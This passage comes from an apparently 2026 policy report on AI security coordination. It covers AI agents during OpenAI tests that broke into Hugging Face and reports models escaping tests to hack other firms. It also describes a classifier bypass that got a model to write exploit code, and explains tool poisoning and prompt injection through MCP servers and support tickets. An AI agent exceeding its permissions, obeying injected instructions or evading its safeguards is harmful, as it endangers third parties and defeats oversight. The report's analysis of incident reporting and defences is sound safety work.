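At that point the project had a first draft of its tools, built on VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's response centre developed in 2020 for coordinating repairs. Akrites had added language models to spot duplicate reports and write patches. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, said he had already received thousands of reports, an estimated 30 percent of them duplicates. Engineers from the member companies were about to attack the platform to test its security, and Robinson expected it to start taking automated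 reports in September.

No one has publicly confirmed that it did. Akrites also has not published the number of flaws it has helped to repair or the number of patches organisations have installed, the latter being JPMorganChase's measure of success.

Some open-source developers distrusted the project from the start. One wrote on the same mailing list that Akrites would take over software from maintainers who were too slow. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites would step in only where no active maintainer existed. The launch announcement supports this reading.

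Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, objected to confidentiality itself. He argued that if one person's language model can find a flaw, an attacker's model can find it too, so keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready may only delay the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers a related argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents make traditional embargoes less effective because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

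Akrites' own figures partly support Corbet. If almost a third of its reports are duplicates, many flaws have more than one finder, and some finders may be criminals. But duplicates are also the reason to have one coordinator, and publishing a flaw at once would reveal it to every attacker who had not found it. It is probably better to keep flaws secret for a shorter time. The missing deadline therefore matters more, because without one a difficult repair could leave users exposed for months to a flaw that attackers already know.

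Akrites also has competition. Poireault counts five such projects that companies and foundations announced within about two months, including Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and Athena, from the security company Chainguard. All three companies also belong to Akrites. A Linux Foundation executive admitted at the launch that many finders might not use Akrites, but said those who did would still reduce the noise for maintainers.

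The US government has added another channel. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report of 15 July, describes a group the administration set up for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws and avoid duplicating work. The White House did not name the developers. That month it also launched Gold Eagle, apparently part of the same effort, and said it would produce a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Linux Foundation has promised to coordinate Akrites with government efforts. Without that coordination, maintainers could receive reports of the same flaw from two official coordinators.

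### SAFE's draft rules

SAFE would instead handle incidents in which AI agents do damage or nearly do. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft on 4 August 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it.

AI developers, companies that use AI agents, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers could all take part. Government agencies could observe but not control the exchange. As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* explains, members would have to report three kinds of incident, as well as certain near misses:

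- an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company could not avoid reporting an event by explaining that its agent mistook the real world for a simulation. For example, an agent in a security test may attack a real computer that it mistakes for part of the exercise.

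Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the instructions the agent received, a record of its steps, the tools it used, and the permissions and passwords it held. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them, which could include ready-made tests and detection rules.

SAFE's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, were still outside the Open Secure AI Alliance in August, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. On 2 September the Alliance still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. Since then there has been no public sign of a final version or of a company filing a report.

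### The Hugging Face break-in against the draft deadlines

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Under SAFE's draft, OpenAI would first have had to warn Hugging Face as soon as possible. The remaining deadlines depend on when OpenAI learned of the break-in. The table shows them for discovery on July 1 and July 31, assuming they all run from the day of discovery.

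| Step in SAFE's draft | Time allowed | Discovery on 1 July | Discovery on 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 4 July | 3 August |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 8 July | 6 August |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 31 July | 30 August |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 29 September | 29 October |

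The break-in was already public when the Alliance published the draft on 4 August. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a short investigation of the agents' behaviour later that month. The public therefore got a factual account of this incident at about the speed set out in SAFE, without SAFE being in place. The draft would have added a confidential first report, a duty to preserve evidence and a date for reporting on repairs.

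The deadlines might have made more difference to less famous cases. In September, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents along with its own scheme for reporting them. By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some of these probably missed SAFE's 30-day deadline, although not all would necessarily have met its definition of a reportable incident.

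OpenAI would have had to warn Hugging Face directly in July, because Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum. The Forum's exchange was working by then, and its third category covers offensive hacking by a model, so OpenAI could have used it to alert its five main competitors. An alert might have helped them check their own test environments, and it would have been worth sending because Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Whether OpenAI sent one is not public.

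Akrites was not ready to take automated reports in July. It handles software flaws, not the conduct of agents, so it could at most have passed on a flaw in an open-source component, if the agents had used one. The government's coordination group also deals with software flaws.

Some information did reach regulators through legal reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, records that OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, while Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

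If SAFE had existed in July, OpenAI would have had no duty to use it unless it had joined. Hugging Face, which helped draft the rules, could have reported the break-in as the victim, but a victim sees only what happened on its own systems. OpenAI held the agents' instructions and the record of their steps, the evidence SAFE's analysts would have needed most.

### Confidentiality and accountability

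Nvidia and the Linux Foundation present SAFE as a version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and other aviation staff confidentially report mistakes. NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names before publishing the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

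Axios reports that SAFE's draft contains no formal safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal consequences for what they disclose. The organisers are relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing, and an Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback". That is mildly encouraging, but the people who had spoken to Nvidia by early August were probably the ones most interested in joining.

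Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they share. In November 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawyer who read that complaint would hesitate to let a client send an outside body a frank account of its failures within four business days.

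Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that one system can seldom serve both learning and accountability. People who fear punishment keep quiet, so a system for learning needs to protect those who report, while one for accountability has to be able to punish companies. An industry that wants both may need separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration alone keeps at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

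SAFE focuses mostly on learning from incidents, but its draft also asks for a public factual report within 30 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which would let a cautious company postpone it for a long time. In aviation, a separate government agency investigates serious accidents whether or not the airline wants it to. Nvidia compares agents' logs to flight recorders, which are used in these compulsory investigations, but SAFE's draft has no power to compel anyone.

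The Forum and GovAI disagree about whether the law should require near misses to be reported. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing because it fears that a legal duty would discourage candor and produce too many reports. GovAI wants a legal duty, and notes that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

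GovAI's argument is stronger for near misses that involve real outside systems. A company may be the only one that knows its agent nearly broke into a hospital's computer systems, and it has a strong incentive to keep that secret. The Forum's concern is more persuasive for minor failures inside a laboratory, since a regulator could receive thousands of reports and learn little from them. GovAI also proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, which would partly address the Forum's objection.

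### Reports from outside researchers

People who do not work for an AI company find many flaws and have the hardest time reporting them. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel summarised a proposal on this problem by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, and a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that revealed it. Some researchers therefore tell nobody, and others tell only one developer even though the flaw affects several.

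The proposal starts with a standard form. The researcher names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and records when it occurred and which of the company's policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also show how often it appears, because a model may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next 99 times.

The researcher would then send the form to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every organisation that could be affected, including developers, suppliers of training data and companies that host models. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and would pay rewards for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

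Akrites has a similar design to this centre, but it handles errors in code, which a maintainer can usually patch. A jailbreak often has no equivalent fix, so the developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, which may also block harmless requests. A centre would therefore have to keep some jailbreaks confidential for a long time, and its collection would be valuable to a thief.

The large number of AI-generated reports makes a centre more useful, but also more expensive, than it looked in March 2025. In January 2026 the developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid reward programme because so many of the reports were worthless. Rewards for AI flaws could attract similar reports, so a centre would need enough staff to check them. The requirement to show how often a flaw appears would help by giving staff a specific claim to test.

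Public databases already accept reports from anyone. Wei and Heim name the AI Incident Database as one of the most prominent. Most of its leading contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim find that such databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. The Forum's members have those details for their own models, but a researcher outside the six companies can get a jailbreak into their exchange only if one of them agrees to pass it on.

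## How did AI companies come to share a scale for rating jailbreaks?

The Frontier Model Forum published a common scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026, after a dispute over one jailbreak had kept an Anthropic model offline for 19 days in June and July. The US government thought the jailbreak serious enough to restrict the model, Anthropic thought it minor, and they had no accepted measure to settle the question. Anthropic drafted a scale with several other companies, and the Forum then issued its own version. The Forum's scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It is open for comment until 21 December, and nobody has yet shown that two people using it would give the same jailbreak the same rating.

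### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin".

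Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on 12 June. The same day, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. According to DW, the order included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

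Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method Amazon had found got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had reached only into the safety margin.

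Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied publicly that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Some outsiders took Anthropic's side, including a cybersecurity chief executive who said Amazon's research had been for defence (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

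Much of this dispute was about the word "jailbreak". Amazon's finding probably was one by the Forum's definition, but Anthropic's main point was that it was harmless. This is easier to accept for the flaws than for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses Fable 5 should block. But if eight other models will write the same code, an attacker gains little by getting it from Fable 5.

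Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Adding up four scores

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic outlined four criteria for judging a jailbreak. It was developing them with Glasswing partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose finding had started the dispute. A fuller draft appeared within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it on 3 July.

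Developers need some way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot prevent all of them. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof from June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, a government learns very little from hearing that someone has found one.

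Anthropic's draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total gives a provisional level. The scale is roughly exponential, so each level is several times more serious than the one below. The Forum's Version 1.0 uses four very similar categories.

| Anthropic's draft (July) | Forum's Version 1.0 (November) | What the draft asks | When the draft gives a low score |
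|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
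| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain if it takes an expert to pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

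Adding up the scores can understate how serious a jailbreak is. One that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four axes, although the first might expose a critical flaw in widely used software. The draft therefore lets assessors raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, when no quick fix exists, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another.

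The floor makes it harder for a company to understate the severity of an embarrassing result. But the company can still influence the four scores that determine the floor. Capability gain matters most because a zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0.

### The same jailbreak, years apart

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging component widely used in business software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at that time, so a jailbreak that got an AI model to find it would have provided a high capability gain and counted as severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same result today would provide no capability gain and rate CJS-0.

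This makes sense for deciding what to fix, since engineers would waste their time blocking something that any free scanner can do. It also means that a rating needs a date, and that an old rating may be far too high. The discoverability score can instead rise over time, since a secret jailbreak scores zero until somebody posts it online.

The rule also favours Anthropic in its dispute with the government. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, and an assessor could rate it as serious only by using discretion. That does not make the rule wrong, but Anthropic wrote the first draft and had just lost its newest product for 19 days over a case that the draft would treat as minor.

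When jailbreaks are rated against a moving baseline, their ratings can fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's biological threshold, would avoid this problem, but it would be less useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first.

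### The Forum's version, and why it came when it did

The Frontier Model Forum had released Version 1.0 of its jailbreak rating framework by 10 November, when Ferreira (2026) covered it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum kept Anthropic's four ideas and renamed three of them. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a "tiered assessment methodology" that combines the four scores.

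The bigger change was in who supported the scale. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named in June, but it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in endorsing Version 1.0. Meta, the Forum's sixth member as of June, gave no statement for the announcement. This is weak evidence that Meta disagreed, since it may have missed the deadline for quotes.

The Forum calls Version 1.0 preliminary. Its documents tend to keep that label, but for this one it has set a deadline for comments and promised an updated version.

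The Forum could fairly say it had planned work of this kind before the government intervened. It had published its long report on cyber risks in February. On 4 June, eight days before the export order, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had made security practices and standards a priority (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He asked for harder benchmarks, clearer legal guidance on sharing information and better risk management standards, but did not propose a scale for jailbreaks. The Forum's members had been privately exchanging jailbreaks for about a year by then. A common rating would have helped them decide which to deal with first, but the Forum had not published one.

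There is better evidence that government pressure set the timing. Anthropic says the events of June "made clear" the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that while the controls were still in force, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Anthropic also says government feedback helped it write the draft.

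Other companies also had reason to worry. The government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. On 4 August the White House met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. A company that expects officials to test its next model has a strong interest in agreeing beforehand on what counts as a bad result.

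Government pressure is therefore probably why a scale appeared in 2026 and why Anthropic wrote the first one. Forum members had somewhere to take the draft because of the Forum's existing work. No public evidence shows that the government asked the Forum for a scale or set a deadline, and the four months between the draft and Version 1.0 look more like ordinary committee work than an emergency.

### What happened to the scale for software flaws

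Both versions resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cited CVSS when it outlined its criteria. The Log4Shell flaw got a CVSS base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't account for how easy it now is to detect.

CVSS has detailed instructions and many experienced users, but those users often disagree on scores. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they rated parts of the score inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. Most users knew about these problems and still found CVSS useful.

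That result should worry the Forum, because jailbreaks are harder to rate than software flaws. A CVSS assessor mostly answers questions about how a piece of software behaves, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Someone rating a jailbreak has to judge how much it would help an expert compared with everything else on the market, and the answer can change with the next model release. Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the rating, which gives them another way to differ.

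Even a consistent score can be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. For years, US federal agencies set their repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because most severe flaws are never exploited. Long after CVSS had become a requirement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced those rules with a method that considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

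The jailbreak scales do somewhat better here, since two of their four categories concern how easily attackers could find and use a technique. But Anthropic's four axes don't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. Each organisation would have to adjust the ratings for its own systems, which most never did with CVSS scores.

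Resilient Cyber also recommended that an independent body, such as OWASP or CoSAI, host the scale, because companies that rate the failures of their own products will struggle to be believed. Its author was not neutral, having helped found OWASP's rival AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many kinds of flaw in AI systems and had reached version 0.8. The recommendation is still reasonable, because the Forum, where the work went instead, admits only frontier developers.

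Other scales already measure different things. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report flaws in AI models, scores a technique out of 10 based on how many vendors and models it affects, how many subjects it works on and how good the answers are. In its worked example, a technique that affects three vendors out of five and seven models out of ten scores 6.95. 0DIN's formula rates a technique as more serious when it works on more companies' models, whereas Anthropic's can rate it as less serious if those models are widely available and give an attacker the same help. MLCommons' benchmark, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, measures how well a whole system resists jailbreaks and does not rate individual ones.

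### Would it settle the next dispute?

The Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It has published no results on either question. A useful test would have the affected company, a rival, a government evaluator and an outside researcher rate the same set of jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. The most important comparison would be between the company's ratings and the government's, because they disagreed in June.

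On the five levels of uptake, the scale ranks as published. None of the five companies that endorsed it said in the announcement that they had used it to rate a jailbreak or would do so. The Forum also announced no required action for any rating, so a member could rate a jailbreak as critical and leave it unfixed without breaking the scale's rules.

In June, Anthropic went further on its own by promising to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the promise would apply very rarely. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks. It could use the ratings to define "significant", for example as level 3 or above,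 but neither Anthropic nor the Forum has proposed this.

A scale alone would probably not have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June. The government acted the day Jassy raised the finding, but Anthropic, Amazon and officials took about two weeks to review Amazon's evidence. The result depended mainly on whether weaker models could do the same things, and someone had to run those models to find out. With a shared scale, everyone would have known which tests to run first, but this would have prevented the shutdown only if the government had been willing to wait for the results.

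## Which threat lists and security guides have the consortia issued, and who uses them?

CoSAI published a risk map and seven guides between July 2025 and May 2026. OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance maintain lists that cover much of the same material. Security vendors and a framework for financial firms refer to OWASP's entries by number. The best outside evidence that anyone uses CoSAI's guides is one citation by the US National Security Agency (NSA). OASIS Open's rules would let CoSAI turn its guides into formal standards, but CoSAI does not appear to have done so with any of them.

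### What a threat taxonomy is for

A threat taxonomy is an agreed classification of the ways someone can attack or misuse a system. A team designing an AI product can check whether each listed attack would work on the product and what would stop it. This makes the team less likely to overlook an attack it has never seen.

Shared names also let people combine records from different organizations, such as a hospital and a bank, to count how often an attack happens. A customer can ask a supplier for protection against a named attack without describing it. A taxonomy identifies the type of attack but not how bad a particular case is, which requires a severity scale.

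### What CoSAI has published

CoSAI set out in its charter (2024) to develop standardised frameworks for AI security, and excluded content problems such as bias and misinformation from its scope. The dates below come from CoSAI's review of its second year (2026) and its *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026).

| Date | Output | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems | Basic rules for building AI agents |
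| September 2025 | Risk Map | Catalogue of risks and controls |
| September 2025 | Signing ML Artifacts | Digital signatures that reveal tampering with a model |
| October 2025 | AI Incident Response Framework V1.0 | What to do when someone attacks an AI system |
| January 2026 | Model Context Protocol Security | Threats to the connections between agents and tools |
| March 2026 | The Future of Agentic Security | Groups of agents working inside companies |
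| April 2026 | Agentic Identity and Access Management | Identifying agents and limiting their access |
| May 2026 | AI Shared Responsibility Framework | Who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong |

The risk map began as Google's work. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced the donation on 16 September. The map divides AI development into data, infrastructure, model and application. It lists the parts of an AI system, the risks to them, the controls that reduce those risks, and the roles of the people who create and use models. CoSAI supplies the map as data files that companies can load into their own software. A Google security executive said the donated framework contained practices that Google already used.

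The incident response framework is for security teams whose existing procedures don't cover attacks such as data poisoning or model theft. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), it contains example incidents, and playbooks that give step-by-step instructions for detecting an attack, containing it and repairing the damage.

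In its charter, CoSAI also promised a checklist and a scorecard for judging how ready an organisation is to manage AI security risks. The scorecard would be the closest thing in the charter to a test that a company could fail, but in July 2026 CoSAI still described contributors as working on both.

### Nearly 40 threats to one protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI agents to call tools and read outside data. A program called an MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, such as a database search, with a written description of each. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call.

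CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts the threats to MCP into 12 categories. The first two cover identity and access, meaning who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. The next six cover harmful inputs, data and code protection, and network security. The last four cover misplaced trust, excessive resource use, the software supply chain and poor record-keeping.

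CoSAI advertises "nearly forty" threats but numbers only 34. It classes seven as new with MCP, eight as known threats that MCP changes or makes worse, and 19 as conventional. The large share of conventional threats is realistic. In one incident CoSAI cites, a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025 let data leak between customers and affected up to 1,000 of them. Companies that serve many customers from one system had to keep each customer's data separate long before AI agents existed.

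One of the seven new threats is tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model into a tool's description. The model may follow them when it reads the description. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI system to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then after its second use switched to one that got the system to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

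CoSAI puts tool poisoning in its fourth category, failures to separate instructions from data. The paper's main table links that category to three safeguards: cleaning inputs, adding guardrails and isolating the model's context. According to a later section, developers should treat everything a server returns as untrusted, including its tool descriptions. They should scan it for hidden instructions and require it to follow a strict data format.

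The paper also recommends that companies install only servers on an approved list, check their digital signatures, and give each one as little access as possible. A signature would reveal that someone had altered a server's software, but not that its owner had designed it to change its description later. Users can also approve each action, but CoSAI lists "approval fatigue" as a threat because people who see too many warnings click yes to all of them.

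An auditor could check whether a company follows some of this advice, such as the rule to verify signatures before installing a server. Checking whether its scanning for hidden instructions is good enough would be harder, because the paper sets no success rate.

CoSAI's governing board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, but the approved version still has the heading "Status: Draft". It also refers to prompt injection as threat 12 in one place but numbers it 11 in the list, an error that matters because other people may cite the numbers. By mid-2026 CoSAI was preparing a second version.

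### One attack, several names

An attacker can send a company a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI model. If an employee then asks an AI coding tool to go through the tickets, the tool may follow those instructions and expose private tables from the company's database. CoSAI reports that researchers demonstrated this kind of attack, an example of prompt injection, using an MCP server for Supabase, a database service. Each of the main threat lists treats prompt injection somewhat differently.

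OWASP has ranked prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications since 2023. On 9 December 2025, it released a separate Top 10 for applications that use AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as malicious content altering what an agent is trying to do.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting access or stealing data. Its design follows that of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which many security teams already know.

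The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is organised around 243 control objectives, which are safeguards an organisation should have in place. CSA groups the threats they address into broad categories.

| List | Name for the attack | How the list treats it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models (2025 edition) | Prompt Injection | First of ten risks. Limit the model's privileges, mark outside content as untrusted, and have a person approve risky actions |
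| OWASP, agents (December 2025) | Agent Goal Hijack | First of ten risks. Much the same advice, applied to an agent's goals and tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | One technique within a longer attack, with direct and indirect forms and links to defences |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Part of "model manipulation" | A reason for controls that an organisation can be asked to show |
| CoSAI, MCP paper | Prompt Injection, plus three narrower entries | Clean inputs, add guardrails and isolate the model's context |

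The lists agree fairly well on what to do. Most of their practical advice aims to limit the damage, mainly by giving the model less access, because nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. CoSAI explains that a model processes its owner's instructions and an outsider's data as one stream, with no firm boundary between them.

The lists differ more on what counts as the same attack. OWASP's first list classifies it by method, while its agent list classifies it by result, a change in the agent's goals, which can also have other causes. CoSAI separates prompt injection from "resource content poisoning", in which the instructions are in a database or document. The support-ticket attack fits the latter definition, but CoSAI describes it as prompt injection. CoSAI's definition of prompt injection also includes instructions in "resources", so the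 two entries overlap.

A company that counted its incidents using CoSAI's categories could report fewer prompt injections than one using OWASP's, even if both had suffered the same attacks. The difference hardly matters to a developer choosing defences, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator or insurer comparing the two companies.

### Evidence that people use the lists

Organisations outside the project use OWASP's agent list. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, lists six of the ten entries. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of the company's security product to at least five. This is advertising, and the company chose which features counted, but it would have little reason to sell the product this way unless it expected customers to recognise the list. Palo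 Alto Networks was a leading CoSAI sponsor in November 2025, but it organised this pitch around OWASP's categories.

CoSAI's risk map links to ATLAS, OWASP's language-model list and two other frameworks, so a reader who knows one of them can find the matching entry. This is good evidence that people who write security guidance use ATLAS and OWASP's list as reference points, but much weaker evidence that people who build AI products read them.

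The NSA's guide to MCP, published in May 2026, is the best evidence that CoSAI's work has reached a government. The guide cites CoSAI's MCP paper once, in its conclusion, as one of several "parallel efforts" with closely related concerns. The link in its reference list goes to the section on what CoSAI's paper does not cover. The two documents recommend many of the same precautions, such as sandboxes, detailed logs and searches for unauthorised servers, but these are standard security measures and the NSA does not credit CoSAI with any of them.

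The NSA made more specific use of OWASP's older work on ordinary software. It cited a 2017 entry on unsafe data handling to explain one weakness in MCP and recommended part of OWASP's standard for checking application security, but it did not cite OWASP's list for language models. OWASP had built a reputation in web security over many years before it wrote about AI, which may explain why its AI lists spread faster than CoSAI's.

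CoSAI develops its documents on GitHub, where they have attracted modest interest. In July 2026, the repository containing the MCP paper had 120 stars and the one for risk governance had 34, while popular software projects have tens of thousands. This comparison may understate how much the guides are used, because people can download and follow them without visiting GitHub. CoSAI says on its resources page that it tracks which documents people open, but it gives no figures.

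Molloy and Wampler (2025) summarized the MCP paper in a guide from the AI Alliance, another industry group. Ian Molloy helped lead the CoSAI group that produced the paper, so the summary isn't independent uptake, though it helped the paper reach more readers.

Almost all the public evidence on the use of the incident response, agent identity and shared responsibility guides comes from statements by CoSAI and its host. There seems to be no public survey of how many organisations use any of these lists. The evidence therefore shows only that CoSAI's guides have been published, which is the first of the five levels of uptake. The agent list has reached the second level, implementation, if we accept the vendor's account of its own product.

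CSA's matrix comes closest to independent testing. In October 2025 CSA launched STAR for AI, an assurance scheme in which a company answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes the answers. For a higher grade, an outside auditor must also certify the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers the ISO standard, which overlaps with the matrix, but not the matrix itself. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reported that CSA has since added an annex on catastrophic risk.

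A safeguard from CoSAI's MCP paper could also protect developers who haven't read the paper, if the people who maintain the protocol built it into MCP itself. Anthropic staff helped write the paper, and CoSAI says it is working with the maintainers. CoSAI mentions no such addition to MCP in its review of its second year.

### Too many guides?

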